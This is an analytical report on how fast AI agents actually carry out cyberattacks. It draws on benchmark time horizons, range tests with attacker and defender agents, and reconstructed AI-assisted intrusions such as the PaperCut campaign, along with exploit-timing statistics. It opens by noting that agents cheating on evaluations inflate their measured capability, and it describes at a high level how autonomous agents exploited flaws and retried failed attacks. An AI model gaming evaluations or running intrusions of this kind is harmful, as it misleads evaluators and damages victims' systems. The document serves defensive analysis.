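Cheating can make an agent's time horizon look longer than it is. METR (2026) found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the model's attempts to cheat. If an agent finds the answer to a task on the test machine and the tester counts this as a success, the horizon can rise even though the agent hasn't shown that it can do work that would take an expert eight hours.

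As with METR's horizons, none of these calculations uses the time the agent took. Suppose two agents solve the same tasks, each of which takes an expert four hours, but one agent needs ten minutes per task and the other needs ten hours. Both have the same horizon, although the first is 24 times as fast as the expert and the second is less than half as fast. A doubled horizon doesn't mean that attacks take half as long. They might take longer on average, because the agent no longer gives up on the hard ones.

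Readers also can't work out how long the agent ran from the token limit. Writing 2.5 million tokens at 50 tokens a second would take almost 14 hours, but if most of the tokens were notes that the model reread, it could reach the same limit in 15 minutes.

### Ranges with a clock

A few range tests do report elapsed time. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) describes an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 that took over a practice network of five Windows servers in 134 minutes. The agent started with an ordinary user's account and ended with control of all three domains, which are groups of computers and accounts under common management. The time is the median of three runs, so it avoids the bias of reporting only the fastest. But dos Santos was testing his own tool, and the network is a public training lab full of deliberate weaknesses.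 The models may have seen solutions to it. His figure of 44.7 minutes per domain is the total divided by three, so individual domains may have taken more or less time.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published times for an AI agent's attacks on several networks, including attacks in which another AI agent defended the network. The attacker ran on Claude Opus 4.6, except in the smallest lab, where it ran on Opus 4.5.

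| Network | Defender | Elapsed time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training lab, 2 machines | None | 1 hour 17 minutes | All 5 flags |
| Training lab, 15 machines | None | 8 hours 3 minutes | 14 of 27 flags |
| Company, about 20 machines | None | 4 hours 11 minutes | 11 machines under full control |
| Company, about 20 machines | Opus 4.6 | 12 hours 9 minutes | 6 machines |
| Company, about 20 machines | alias2-mini, a smaller model | 4 hours 45 minutes | 11 machines |
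| Hospital and government agency, about 15 machines | None | About 48 hours over several sessions | 16 machines |
| Hospital and government agency, about 15 machines | Opus 4.6 | Stopped after 6 hours 53 minutes | No machines |
| Hospital and government agency, about 15 machines | alias2-mini | Stopped after 4 hours 39 minutes | No machines |

The undefended attacks took far longer than the minutes often reported for contests. The company that supplied the last two networks designed its exercises to last between four and 24 hours. The agent's time of 4 hours 11 minutes is near the short end of that range, and its time of 48 hours is twice the maximum. The company's figures are planned durations, not measured human times, but comparing them with the agent's times doesn't suggest that it was tens or hundreds of times as fast as people.

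Even the elapsed times need to be read with care. The time of 4 hours 11 minutes comes from the better of two sessions. In the other, some machines crashed, and the agent controlled six after about five hours. The agent also sometimes paused until its operator told it to continue. A session can also last much longer than the decisive part of the attack. Against alias2-mini, the attacker had copied the company's account data and controlled its central server after about 1 hour 44 minutes, but the session ran for 4 hours 45 minutes. A defender who planned around the longer figure would have about three hours less than expected.

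When no one was defending the company network, the agent exploited no software flaws. It used default and reused passwords and the company's own administration tools, so faster patching would not have slowed it.

### Ranges with defenders

The defending agents had big advantages. They started 30 minutes before the attacker, knew the layout of the network and had administrator passwords for every machine. On the company network, the Opus 4.6 defender used this access to change passwords and block the attacker's address. This tripled the attack time, but the defender left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker got in through that system and found the new passwords in the logs.

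Part of the threefold delay may be luck, since it compares one defended run with the better of two undefended ones. The alias2-mini defender noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for the other defender, but it changed no domain passwords and later locked itself out of its own machine. The attack took about as long as it had without a defender, so noticing the intruder early did not delay the attack when the response was poor.

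On the network of the hospital and the government agency, the Opus 4.6 defender detected the attack within 32 minutes and had blocked it after 48 minutes. The attacker spent the remaining six hours looking for a way around the block and found none. The attacker took 16 machines without a defender and none with one, which is encouraging for defenders but weaker evidence than it seems, because the undefended attack took 48 hours and the researchers stopped the defended one after seven. A fairer comparison is with the first undefended session, in which the attacker had taken three machines after 4 hours 10 minutes.

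The alias2-mini defender also kept the attacker out of this network, even though it put many of its protections in the wrong places. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute that result mainly to strong passwords and other protections the network already had. Those existing protections were also in place during the undefended attack, which eventually succeeded, so a longer session might have ended differently.

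In a further set of tests with a 60-minute limit, a defender tried to secure the network before the attacker could capture any flags. On a network of six machines with no defender, the attacker captured its first flag after 29 minutes. A defender with administrator access to all the machines needed at most 15 minutes to secure them, and the attacker then captured nothing. The same happened on a network of 30 machines, where the first flag had taken 22 minutes without a defender. But on the larger network, the defenders won by blocking connections so thoroughly that nobody could reach the servers, which would also halt a real company's business.

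Defending only one machine helped much less. When the defender guarded one web server out of ten, the attacker used the others and captured its first flag after 34 minutes instead of 22.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a larger set of networks, with 156 internal machines across eight ranges. Some had antivirus software or honeypots, which are decoy machines that raise an alarm when attacked. GPT-5.5 running in Codex did best, solving 31.7% of the tasks on these networks, or 46.3% when given specific hints about the flaws. The agents sometimes altered their attacks to get past the defences, but they also triggered honeypots and left visible traces. The paper limited runs by the number of steps and reports no elapsed times, so its results can't show how much the defences slowed the agents. The results suggest that success on "The Last Ones" overstates how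 reliably the same models would get through a network that can raise an alarm. GPT-5.5 completed that range in three of ten attempts, but any alarms it set off there didn't count against it.

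## Timelines of real intrusions that used AI

Alarms and firewalls can slow real attackers, who also choose when to start, when to take a break and which victims to pursue. Investigators have reconstructed only a few AI-assisted intrusions in enough detail to separate these delays from the speed of the agents. The fullest record is of a campaign in August and September 2026 against PaperCut, a program that schools and companies use to manage printing.

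### Four days or four hours

PaperCut warned its customers about two flaws on Thursday 27 August. Together, the flaws let an outsider run commands on a PaperCut server. An attacker who probably speaks Russian began working on them the following Monday, according to GreyNoise, using a model from DeepSeek inside OpenAI's Codex software. GreyNoise published a time for each stage:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
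|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker creates a workspace and downloads the advisory and both versions of PaperCut |
| 15:18 | First list of possible targets |
| 15:54 | Comparison of the two versions and work on exploits |
| 16:04 | The software asks the attacker for permission to continue |
| 16:09 | A new scanning tool finds 462 possible targets |
| 16:35 | The attacker sets up a practice network |
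| 18:39 | First break-in at a real victim, in Australia |
| 20:50 | Attack kits for individual targets are ready |
| 21:00 | The attacker confirms control of the Australian victim's domain |
| 1 September, 07:00 | More work on the target list |
| 08:30 | The mass campaign begins |
| 23:12 | Last break-in of the day, with more than 223 systems taken |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last break-in on GreyNoise's timeline |

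The first break-in came about four days after the advisory, but the attacker worked on it for only 3 hours 55 minutes, roughly 4% of that time. It isn't known why the attacker didn't start sooner. A weekend fell in between, and the attacker had been targeting products from several other companies since early July, so other work may have taken priority.

The 3 hours 55 minutes are a better measure of what the agents contributed, although the attacker already had servers, a collection of public hacking tools and a list of countries to avoid from earlier campaigns. One of the first steps was to search the internet for existing exploits. GreyNoise describes the workspace as empty, but *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, the security company Blackpoint's account of files that the attacker had left openly accessible, mentions an archived earlier version of the project. That version may be only hours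 older, because the oldest activity Blackpoint recovered also dates from 31 August.

The end of the interval is also slightly uncertain. GreyNoise mentions tests on servers in Africa at about 15:54, so the attacker may have been probing other people's systems well before the first successful break-in.

The next event on the timeline came 4 minutes 49 seconds after the pause for human permission began, so the pause accounts for at most 2% of the time to the first victim. GreyNoise lists nothing between 21:00 that evening and 07:00 UTC, which is midnight to 10:00 in Moscow. If the attacker lives in that time zone, they may have been asleep during this gap, the longest in the campaign. The timeline contains only selected events, so some work may have continued overnight, but the mass campaign didn't begin until 17 hours 45 minutes after the attacker created the workspace.

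### Eleven organisations in 26 seconds

Once the mass campaign began, the attacker broke into 11 organisations in the first 26 seconds, or one every 2.4 seconds. The pace then slowed. The attacker had broken into 78 organisations by the end of the first hour, an average of one every 46 seconds. By the last break-in that day, the average was about one system every four minutes.

These rates depend heavily on how many attacks ran at once. GreyNoise counted hundreds of simultaneous connections to the attacking server. If the 26 seconds started at the launch, each of the 11 break-ins could have taken up to 26 seconds, and the 2.4-second figure would be low only because the attacks ran in parallel.

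A script can work at this speed without any AI. In January 2003, the Slammer worm, a tiny fixed program, infected tens of thousands of machines within about ten minutes, although a patch for the flaw it used had been available for six months. *PaperCut NG/MF Zero-Day*, by the security company watchTowr, reports that an attacker took over one of the company's decoy PaperCut servers in under five seconds. That time covers running a finished exploit and then restoring the server's settings.

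GreyNoise attributes the mass campaign to hundreds of AI agents. According to Blackpoint, an ordinary automated program worked through up to 200 targets at a time, and other ordinary tools filtered targets and retried failed attacks. The agents may have started and supervised the program. Either way, an ordinary program would have been enough to achieve the 26-second time, so this figure is the weakest evidence of what AI added, even though it is the most dramatic.

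Blackpoint thinks AI contributed mainly between runs. One file from 1 September sorts 291 failed targets by cause. In 161 cases, the attack reached its final step but the expected output never appeared. In another 60, the attacker's code ran but a later step failed. The AI-assisted workflow then changed the code, regrouped the targets and tried again, with notes kept on what to do next. After one such fix, the attacker completed eight more targets.

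The attacker had passed 517 targets to the program that day. If the 291 failures came from the same run, 56% of the targets failed at some stage, and someone had to work out why. Blackpoint concludes that AI mostly reduced the human effort needed for this. Even if no single break-in became faster, one person could keep a campaign going that would otherwise have needed a team. The saving can't be calculated because nobody recorded how many hours the attacker worked.

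GreyNoise and Blackpoint also describe the attacker's role differently. GreyNoise told SC Media (*PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*) that the "overwhelming majority of the tasks were autonomous", with a handful of apparent human interruptions. Blackpoint writes that the campaign "is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". Both can be right, because an agent can carry out nearly all the tasks while a person chooses the flaw, sets the goals and stops a scan that is taking too long, as the attacker did at least once.

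### Control of the domain

GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised PaperCut systems, belonging to 395 identified organisations and some unidentified ones. The attacker collected passwords or other credentials from 280 of these systems and gained control of the domain at 12 organisations, or about 3% of those identified.

The agents' success rate can't be calculated from this low share because the number of attempts is unknown. The attacker hadn't followed up on every break-in when GreyNoise last looked, so the other 97% of victims include some where the attacker tried and failed and some where nobody had tried. According to Blackpoint, security software also blocked some of the attacker's tools.

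In the intrusions where the attacker gained control of the domain, doing so took between five and 144 minutes. At some victims, however, several days passed between the break-in and domain control because the attacker was idle. The range must therefore leave out idle days, which makes it closer to working time than to elapsed time. Some victims had much longer to notice the intruder than the range suggests.

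Some of the variation probably comes from the attacker's preparation. Compromising the Australian victim took about 140 minutes, but the attacker spent most of that time building the attack kits and confirmed control ten minutes after they were ready. The attacker used a finished kit against later victims.

Weaknesses in the victims' networks also helped the attackers move quickly. At some victims, the PaperCut server already had administrator rights over the domain, so the attacker had very little left to do. Others had not fixed flaws from 2021. A competent intruder with the same public tools could probably have used either weakness within minutes. The seven minutes at an American high school therefore show how little time a poorly protected organisation may have, but they are weak evidence that agents are faster than people at this stage.

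Ordinary defences still worked in places. At least once, Cloudflare's web application firewall, which filters requests before they reach a server, stopped the attack.

### Other people with the same flaws

The best available comparison for the four hours comes from other people who worked on the same flaws that week.

| Who | When they had a working attack | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown attackers | Before the advisory of 27 August | Unknown |
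| Security researchers, including Huntress | Within a day of the advisory | Language models wrote the exploits |
| Attackers on watchTowr's decoys | From 30 August, 18:00 | Unknown |
| GreyNoise's attacker | 31 August, 18:39 | Agents throughout |

The researchers' times come from *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). watchTowr shifted its times slightly to protect its decoys, but not enough to change the order. The attacker with hundreds of agents was therefore among the later ones to exploit the flaws, but stood out for the number of victims.

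watchTowr's own researchers also found a way around PaperCut's first patch on the day it came out, which suggests that skilled people can analyse flaws like these within hours. Whether they used AI isn't known. If an expert would have needed a full working day for the exploit, the agents' 3 hours 55 minutes would make them about twice as fast in working time. If the expert would also have needed half a day, they would have been about equally fast. Neither figure is a measurement, but both seem more plausible than a ratio in the hundreds.

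One attacker targeting watchTowr's decoys failed at first to install remote-control software and came back 52 minutes later with a corrected version. A person then appears to have taken over, since the operator paused between actions, once for more than five minutes, as if reading the results. The agents in GreyNoise's campaign also found and fixed a bug on 1 September, but GreyNoise doesn't report how long that took, so the repair times can't be compared.

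Attackers have also exploited new flaws much sooner than four days after disclosure. Risky Bulletin's *APTs go after the React2Shell vulnerability within hours* reported that in December 2025, government-backed groups targeted React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, within hours of its disclosure. They may have had some help from AI, but well-prepared groups clearly did not need the PaperCut attacker's set-up to start quickly.

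### Eight minutes in a cloud account

Brucato and Clark (2026) describe a faster takeover in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*. On 28 November 2025, an intruder stole credentials for an organisation's account in Amazon's cloud and had administrator rights eight minutes later. The eight minutes include exploring the account and looking for users with more rights, but not the search for the credentials, which were in publicly readable storage.

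Brucato and Clark of the security company Sysdig inferred from traces in the cloud account that the intruder had used AI. They had no access to the intruder's computer, and most of the traces have other possible explanations.

| Clue | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Code with comments and thorough error handling | Careful programmers write this way too |
| The speed at which the code appeared | The intruder had prepared it beforehand |
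| Account numbers that did not belong to the victim, including digits in simple ascending order | Such numbers are common placeholders in documentation |
| A session named after Claude | The intruder also used Claude models through the victim's account |
| A link to an Anthropic code repository that does not exist | Hard to explain without a language model |

The made-up repository is good evidence that the intruder used a language model at some point. But it appears in a script for renting powerful servers, which the intruder tried to do after gaining administrator rights. It is therefore little help in explaining how the intruder got those rights in eight minutes.

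Also, if investigators conclude that an intruder used AI because the intrusion was fast, they can't use that intrusion as evidence that AI makes intruders fast without reasoning in a circle.

The method of gaining administrator rights was already documented. The intruder replaced a piece of the victim's code three times, each time to target a different account or correct the attempt, and the first target did not have administrator rights. A person who had prepared the code in advance could have made these changes within eight minutes. Writing it from scratch in that time would have been much harder, especially while exploring an unfamiliar account. AI may therefore have made it possible to improvise a task that once required preparation, but the traces don't show whether this intruder was improvising.

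The intruder had more trouble in later stages, failing five times to start the server they wanted before settling for a smaller one, which they shut down after five minutes. They had also written code for a back door, but it required a user that never existed in the victim's account, and they lost access before installing it.

### Thousands of requests

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign, which the company says it found and stopped (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). According to SecureWorld's news report *Anthropic*, the company attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-backed group that targeted about 30 organisations. AI did 80–90% of the work, from reconnaissance to preparing stolen data, and the attackers sent the model thousands of requests, sometimes several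 per second.

Requests per second measure how much work the attackers did in parallel, not how fast they broke in. In the developers' logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, each step took 28 seconds on average. At that pace, about 85 agents working at once would send three requests per second, though each would be no faster than a developer's coding assistant. Divided among 30 targets, that would be about three agents per target.

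The 80–90% figure doesn't measure speed either. Suppose an agent does 90 of an intrusion's 100 steps at the same pace, taking 42 minutes, and each of the other ten steps waits for a person. If each wait is the median in those logs, the waits add 14 minutes. If each is the average, they add almost eight hours. So an intrusion with the same share of AI work could take less than an hour or a whole working day.

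PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that security experts also doubted the 80–90% figure. The figure depends on what counts as a unit of work. If every action counts equally, an agent's scan of a thousand addresses counts for far more than a person's choice of which organisation to attack, though the choice may matter more.

Attackers have automated scanning for decades, and an ordinary script could also have sent many requests per second, but it couldn't have read the results from 30 organisations and decided what to try next. A team of skilled people could have done that, but in its account Anthropic didn't compare the campaign with how long such a team would have taken. The campaign is better evidence that agents can replace much of an attacker's staff than that they shorten an intrusion by any particular factor.

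### Attacks that start with the patch

Google's investigators reported two further cases in 2026. In the September case, an intruder got into an organisation's cloud systems, then used an AI coding chatbot and written instructions to set up agents that scanned for and collected credentials. The intruder obtained thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The agents fixed problems and changed their internet addresses without an operator.

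The total gives little information about the time for any single victim. If the agents collected 3,000 credentials in six hours, for example, the average would be one every 7.2 seconds, a pace that an ordinary script can also reach. The pace is less interesting than the attacker's ability to assemble the system after the break-in and leave it to deal with unexpected problems. It isn't clear how much of the six hours went into building the system, so they can't be compared with the time a programmer would take to write a script for the same job.

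At that point, Google had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes one that Google found on a server the attackers had left exposed. The system, which Google calls exploit_agent, continuously compares widely used web software before and after each patch, works out which flaw the patch fixes, writes an exploit and runs it. According to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Google's analysts believe this was the first attack in which AI carried out every stage of the intrusion without a human.

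Otto and Riley report no elapsed time from a patch to an exploit or from an exploit to a victim. The design still affects speed because it removes the wait before work starts. If a system like exploit_agent had started on the PaperCut flaws as soon as the patch came out and worked at that attacker's pace, it would have compromised its first victim in about four hours instead of four days.

This is also the case where AI has the clearest advantage over a script. A script can download every new version of a program and list the changes, but it usually can't tell which change fixes a security flaw or write an exploit for it. A skilled person can do both, but not for every patch to many programs at any hour of the day. Even if the person worked just as fast, AI would have the advantage of starting promptly every time.

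It is less certain how well exploit_agent does this in practice. The server held data from victims, mostly French websites in media, entertainment and education, but it also held conventional tools for guessing passwords and exploring networks, and the attackers may have used those tools to get the data. Otto and Riley give no success rate. Hundreds of supposed exploits for the PHP2Shell flaws appeared within days of the October patches, but Otto reports that most didn't work. A system that runs whatever it writes would waste some time on such failures. It would also leave many traces, which Google says makes these systems easier to detect.

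Somebody still had to set the system up. A comment in its configuration file marks where the user should enter the keys for the AI models. "No human in the loop" therefore describes only the running attack and excludes the time people spent building and maintaining the system.

### Why the known cases are fast

Security companies write about only a few of the intrusions they investigate. A takeover in eight minutes makes a better headline than one in three weeks, so published cases probably make AI-assisted intrusions look faster than they usually are. The fastest time also tends to fall as the number of intrusions grows, even if attackers don't get any faster. For example, if intrusion times follow an exponential distribution with an average of ten hours, the fastest of 100 intrusions takes six minutes on average, and the fastest of 200 takes three minutes.

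The same effect can occur within one campaign. If domain takeover times followed the same kind of distribution with an average of one hour, the fastest of 12 would take five minutes on average, which happens to match GreyNoise's fastest time. The 12 cases may not follow this distribution, but a fastest time of five minutes is compatible with an average of an hour. CrowdStrike's figures show a similar gap, with a fastest breakout time of 27 seconds and an average of 29 minutes, according to AI CERTs.

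Some cases are known only because the attackers were careless. The PaperCut attacker left a directory of files open to anyone, and Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, learned about another autonomous campaign when the agent accidentally made its own files public. The known cases don't show whether more careful attackers are slower because they take time to hide, or faster because they are more skilled.

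Unit 42's case also had little impact, which makes it a useful exception. Agents may often move around a network for days and achieve nothing, but victims have little reason to investigate such intrusions and might not recognise that AI was involved.

Each investigator also sees only part of the activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attempts to misuse Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. The PaperCut attacker used a DeepSeek model. Attackers who run a downloaded model on their own machines leave no records with its developer. An investigator who sees only the victim's network often can't tell whether a person, a script or an agent sent a command.

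In such cases, investigators may rely on speed to judge whether AI was used. Brucato and Clark treated fast work as a sign of AI, while watchTowr treated pauses as a sign of a person. Both are reasonable guesses, but sorting intrusions this way would make AI look faster even if it had no effect. If people with and without AI took the same range of times, and investigators labeled the fastest half of the intrusions "AI" and the slowest half "human", the AI group would be faster on average because of the labeling alone. A fair comparison needs evidence of AI use that doesn't depend on speed, such as the attacker's own files. It also needs intrusions without AI against similar victims.

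The companies that publish these cases also sell defences against them, and Anthropic and Google sell AI models. This gives them a reason to emphasise speed, though not necessarily to misreport times. The PaperCut record is the most trustworthy because GreyNoise published detailed times, and Blackpoint independently found files from the same operation that also place its start on 31 August. However, both companies relied heavily on traces from the same attacker's server, so their agreement confirms what happened in that campaign but not how typical it was.

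## Statistics on how soon disclosed flaws are attacked

Several security companies keep databases that cover hundreds of attacked flaws a year, whether or not the attacks made the news. The averages they publish for 2025 range from minus seven days to 120 days. The companies measure different intervals and disagree about which flaws belong to 2025.

### Five measures of one year

Kutscher says Mandiant's mean of minus seven days is an estimate. Rapid7's *Decoding the Accelerated Cyber Attack Cycle* (2026) covers only new flaws with a severity score of at least 7 out of 10. Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* measures the time from disclosure to the first observed exploitation, while VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) measures from the CVE record to the earliest evidence of exploitation.

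Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* gives both a median and a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest 5% of values.

| Source | Start | End | Flaws counted | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher (Mandiant) | Patch | First exploitation | Exploited flaws that Google tracks | Mean −7 days | |
| Rapid7 | Publication | CISA listing | New, severe flaws | Median 5.0 days, mean 28.5 | |
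| Flashpoint | Disclosure | First observed exploitation | Exploited flaws in its own database | Mean 44 days | |
| Zero Day Clock | Entry in the US national database | Earliest sign of exploitation | Exploited flaws with a CVE number from that year (483 and 44) | Median 0 days, trimmed mean 21 | Median 0 days, trimmed mean 2.4 (by May) |
| VulnCheck | CVE record | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Flaws first known to be under attack in that period (884 and 495) | Median 120 days | Median 80 days (first half) |

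The medians from Zero Day Clock and VulnCheck for 2025 are four months apart, even though Zero Day Clock takes 74% of its exploitation dates from VulnCheck, according to Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*. They differ because VulnCheck groups flaws by the year of the first known attack, whereas Zero Day Clock groups them by the year of disclosure. For example, a flaw disclosed in 2019 and first attacked in 2025 adds a delay of about six years to VulnCheck's figures for 2025, but to Zero Day Clock's figures for 2019. VulnCheck's figures for 2025 include 320 flaws (36%) that had been public for more than a year before the first known attack, and none of these can appear under 2025 on Zero Day Clock.

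VulnCheck's median is more useful for deciding whether old, unpatched systems still need attention. Zero Day Clock's median is closer to what most people mean by time-to-exploit, but it can't be complete for recent flaws because attackers may start using them years from now.

All five averages leave out flaws with no known attacks, which are the great majority. Zero Day Clock's data cover about 1.5% of the CVEs published since 2018. A median of zero days means that attackers had used half of the flaws in this small group by the day their database entries appeared, so it doesn't show how soon a typical new flaw is attacked.

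Other reports on exploitable flaws don't measure attacks. Synack (2026), for example, analysed more than 11,000 flaws identified in its customers' systems. Such data can show how quickly the customers fixed the flaws, but not when an attacker first used one.

### Figures credited to the wrong report

Several news sites credit Mandiant with numbers that other companies published. For example, Claw Times writes that Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* found that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation fell from over 700 days in 2020 to 44 days in 2025. Those figures come from Flashpoint, which gave the 2020 figure as 745 days.

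Claw Times and AlgeriaTech News also attribute to Mandiant the claim that attackers exploit 28.3% of CVEs within 24 hours of disclosure. The figure comes from *2025 Q1 Trends in Vulnerability Exploitation* (Garrity, 2025) and refers to about 45 of the 159 flaws that VulnCheck first learned were under attack in the first quarter of 2025, not to 28.3% of all CVEs. The share of all CVEs is much smaller. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 1.4 attacked flaws to its list for every 100 CVEs published, and attackers had used 23% of those flaws by the day of publication, or roughly one for every 300 CVEs.

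Foxxe Labs' *From Zero-Day to Exploit in 10 Hours* says that Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* reports a median of ten hours from disclosure to a working exploit. Mandiant's figure is actually a negative mean, and it measures the time to an attack rather than to a working exploit.

### How an average falls below zero

A few flaws that attackers use before the patch is out can pull Mandiant's mean below zero, even if most attacks come after the patch. Suppose attackers first use eight flaws five days after the patch and two flaws 60 days before it. The mean is

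$$\frac{8 \times 5 + 2 \times (-60)}{10} = -8 \text{ days}$$

while the median is plus five days. Owners had five days to install the patch for eight of the ten flaws, but a headline based on the mean would say that attackers are eight days ahead.

The sign of the mean is also a poor guide to how common such early attacks are. In 2023, attackers used 70% of the 138 flaws in Mandiant's analysis before a patch existed, yet the mean was still positive, at five days, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. Long delays for some of the other flaws must have outweighed the early attacks.

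Late database entries also produce negative values on Zero Day Clock. Jericho points out that CVE records don't contain the actual disclosure date. He cites the extreme case of a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that became public in 1983 but has a CVE number from 1999. Zero Day Clock discards delays below minus 180 days for this reason, but an entry that is two weeks late stays in the data.

Zero Day Clock also classes a flaw as a zero-day if the first sign of exploitation came on the same day as the database entry, because many of its sources record only the date. According to Jericho, it lists 320 zero-days for 2024, compared with 89 in VulnDB, the Flashpoint database that Jericho works on. Jericho has an interest in the comparison but plausibly attributes the gap to the fact that VulnDB records the date of disclosure separately.

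People sometimes file a CVE record because they have seen an attack. Garrity (2026) notes in *State of Exploitation 2026* that VulnCheck published the records for 81 of the 884 flaws in its 2025 figures, some of them with Shadowserver, an organisation that monitors attacks across the internet. If VulnCheck wrote all 81 after someone had seen an attack, they would make up almost a third of the 256 flaws attacked by publication day. That is an upper limit, but it suggests that a good part of this group reflects how people file records rather than how fast attackers work.

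### Why the latest year looks fastest

All recorded attacks on flaws published this year came after short delays, because there hasn't been time for long ones. Statisticians call this truncation or right-censoring. It makes attacks on the latest year's flaws look faster than they will once later attacks are counted.

In the following invented example, attackers behave in exactly the same way every year. On 1 January of each year, developers disclose 100 flaws that attackers will eventually use:

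- 20 flaws ten days before disclosure
- 30 on the day itself
- 10 after ten days
- 20 after 100 days
- 10 after 500 days
- 10 after 1,000 days

An analyst collects the data on 1 April 2026.

| Year of disclosure | Attacked so far | Mean delay so far | Attacked by disclosure day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 169 days | 50% |
| 2024 | 90 | 77 days | 56% |
| 2025 | 80 | 24 days | 63% |
| 2026 | 60 | −1.7 days | 83% |

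The mean appears to fall from almost six months to below zero, and zero-days to become dominant, although nothing has changed. Zero Day Clock's guide lists trimmed means of 127, 53, 21 and 2.4 days for the same four years, and zero-day shares of 42%, 48%, 54% and 68%. A decline of this shape can appear without attackers getting faster, but the resemblance doesn't prove that the real decline is an artefact, because other delays would give other numbers.

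Gerlach (2026), in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, reports that Zero Day Clock's mean for 2026 had reached minus 23 hours by August. He acknowledges that data for recent years are incomplete, but argues that this can only pull a number towards zero, not make it negative. The example shows that missing data can make a mean negative. Its early attacks are real, but its mean for 2026 flaws is below zero only because delays of 100, 500 and 1,000 days are not yet recorded. By 2029, that mean will be 169 days.

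Gerlach also argues that a trimmed mean can turn negative only if most of the flaws are attacked before disclosure. But in the example, only 20 of the 60 flaws have negative delays, and the mean is negative both before trimming (−1.7 days) and after (−1.9 days). He expects the size of the real figure to change as more of the year's data comes in, but not its sign. Yet the figure was +1.6 days when Jericho wrote in March and +2.4 days in May, based on only 44 flaws.

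Tom's Hardware drew a similar conclusion from another Zero Day Clock chart, in which all of the 2026 flaws had been exploited within six weeks, while about 24% of the 2025 flaws had not. The chart includes only flaws that attackers eventually exploited, so the unexploited share always falls to zero. If the chart were drawn on 12 February for flaws published since 1 January, the share would reach zero within six weeks however fast attackers acted, because no flaw would be more than six weeks old.

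The trend probably starts too high as well as ending too low. Jericho notes that almost nobody kept systematic lists of attacked flaws in 2018. CISA's list began in November 2021, and Zero Day Clock uses the date when CISA added a flaw if it has no earlier date. A flaw that attackers used in January 2018, within days of its publication, would then appear with a delay of almost four years. Only 7% of Zero Day Clock's dates come from CISA, but other lists may also have recorded old attacks late.

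Neither problem explains the whole trend. Multiplying the shares in Zero Day Clock's guide by the number of flaws gives about 52 zero-days for 2018 and 298 for 2024. Truncation only hides late attacks, so it can't explain this increase. Either attackers used far more flaws by publication day, or people became much better at noticing and recording such attacks.

### Comparing flaws at the same age

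A fairer comparison uses the same length of time after publication for each year's flaws. VulnCheck counted roughly 200 flaws from the first half of 2026 that were attacked within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. The earlier figures must also cover half-years, because VulnCheck's 2025 data contain 336 such flaws for the whole year. The number of CVEs grew much faster, so the share of new flaws attacked within a month fell. The 2026 count may still rise a little as late evidence comes in.

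The median dropped from 120 days to 80 even though early attacks didn't become more common. VulnCheck's full breakdown shows where the change took place.

| Delay from CVE record to first known attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 31 days, including attacks before publication | 38.0% | 38.6% |
| 32 days to one year | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| One to two years | 10.4% | 11.3% |
| More than two years | 25.8% | 18.6% |

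The share of newly attacked flaws that were less than a month old hardly changed. The median age fell because fewer were more than two years old and more were between one month and one year old. Attackers may have been getting to known flaws sooner, but they also had more young flaws to choose from, because developers and researchers published 45% more CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the six months before. That increase would have lowered the typical age of a newly attacked flaw even if attackers had picked flaws at random.

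In the data, the share of flaws that attackers had used by publication day rose from 23.6% in 2024 to 29.0% in 2025, then fell to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. Comparing only 2024 and 2025 would suggest that attackers were getting faster.

### PHP2Shell

PHP2Shell is the nickname of two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The developers released emergency patches on 21 October 2026, and the first CVE record appeared at 13:48 UTC the same day. The time-to-exploit ranges from minus four days to almost a week, depending on where the interval ends.

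GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) gives the times of the record, the first related activity on GreyNoise's sensors, the CISA listing and the first successful attack on one of the sensors. Amazon logged an attempt four days before the patch. SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) that attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers had succeeded by 26 October.

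| End of the interval | Date | Time-to-exploit |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt that Amazon logged | About 17 October | −4 days, from the patch |
| First related activity on GreyNoise's sensors | 21 October, 08:36 | −5 hours 12 minutes, from the CVE record |
| Successful attack on a researcher's decoys | By 26 October | At most 5 days |
| CISA listing | 26 October | 5 days |
| First successful attack on GreyNoise's sensors | 28 October, 05:14 | 6 days 15 hours |

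These dates are consistent. GreyNoise recorded the first success on its own sensors, which are a tiny sample of the internet, so attackers could easily have succeeded elsewhere first. The researcher's decoys show that they did, and CISA listed the flaws two days before GreyNoise recorded a success.

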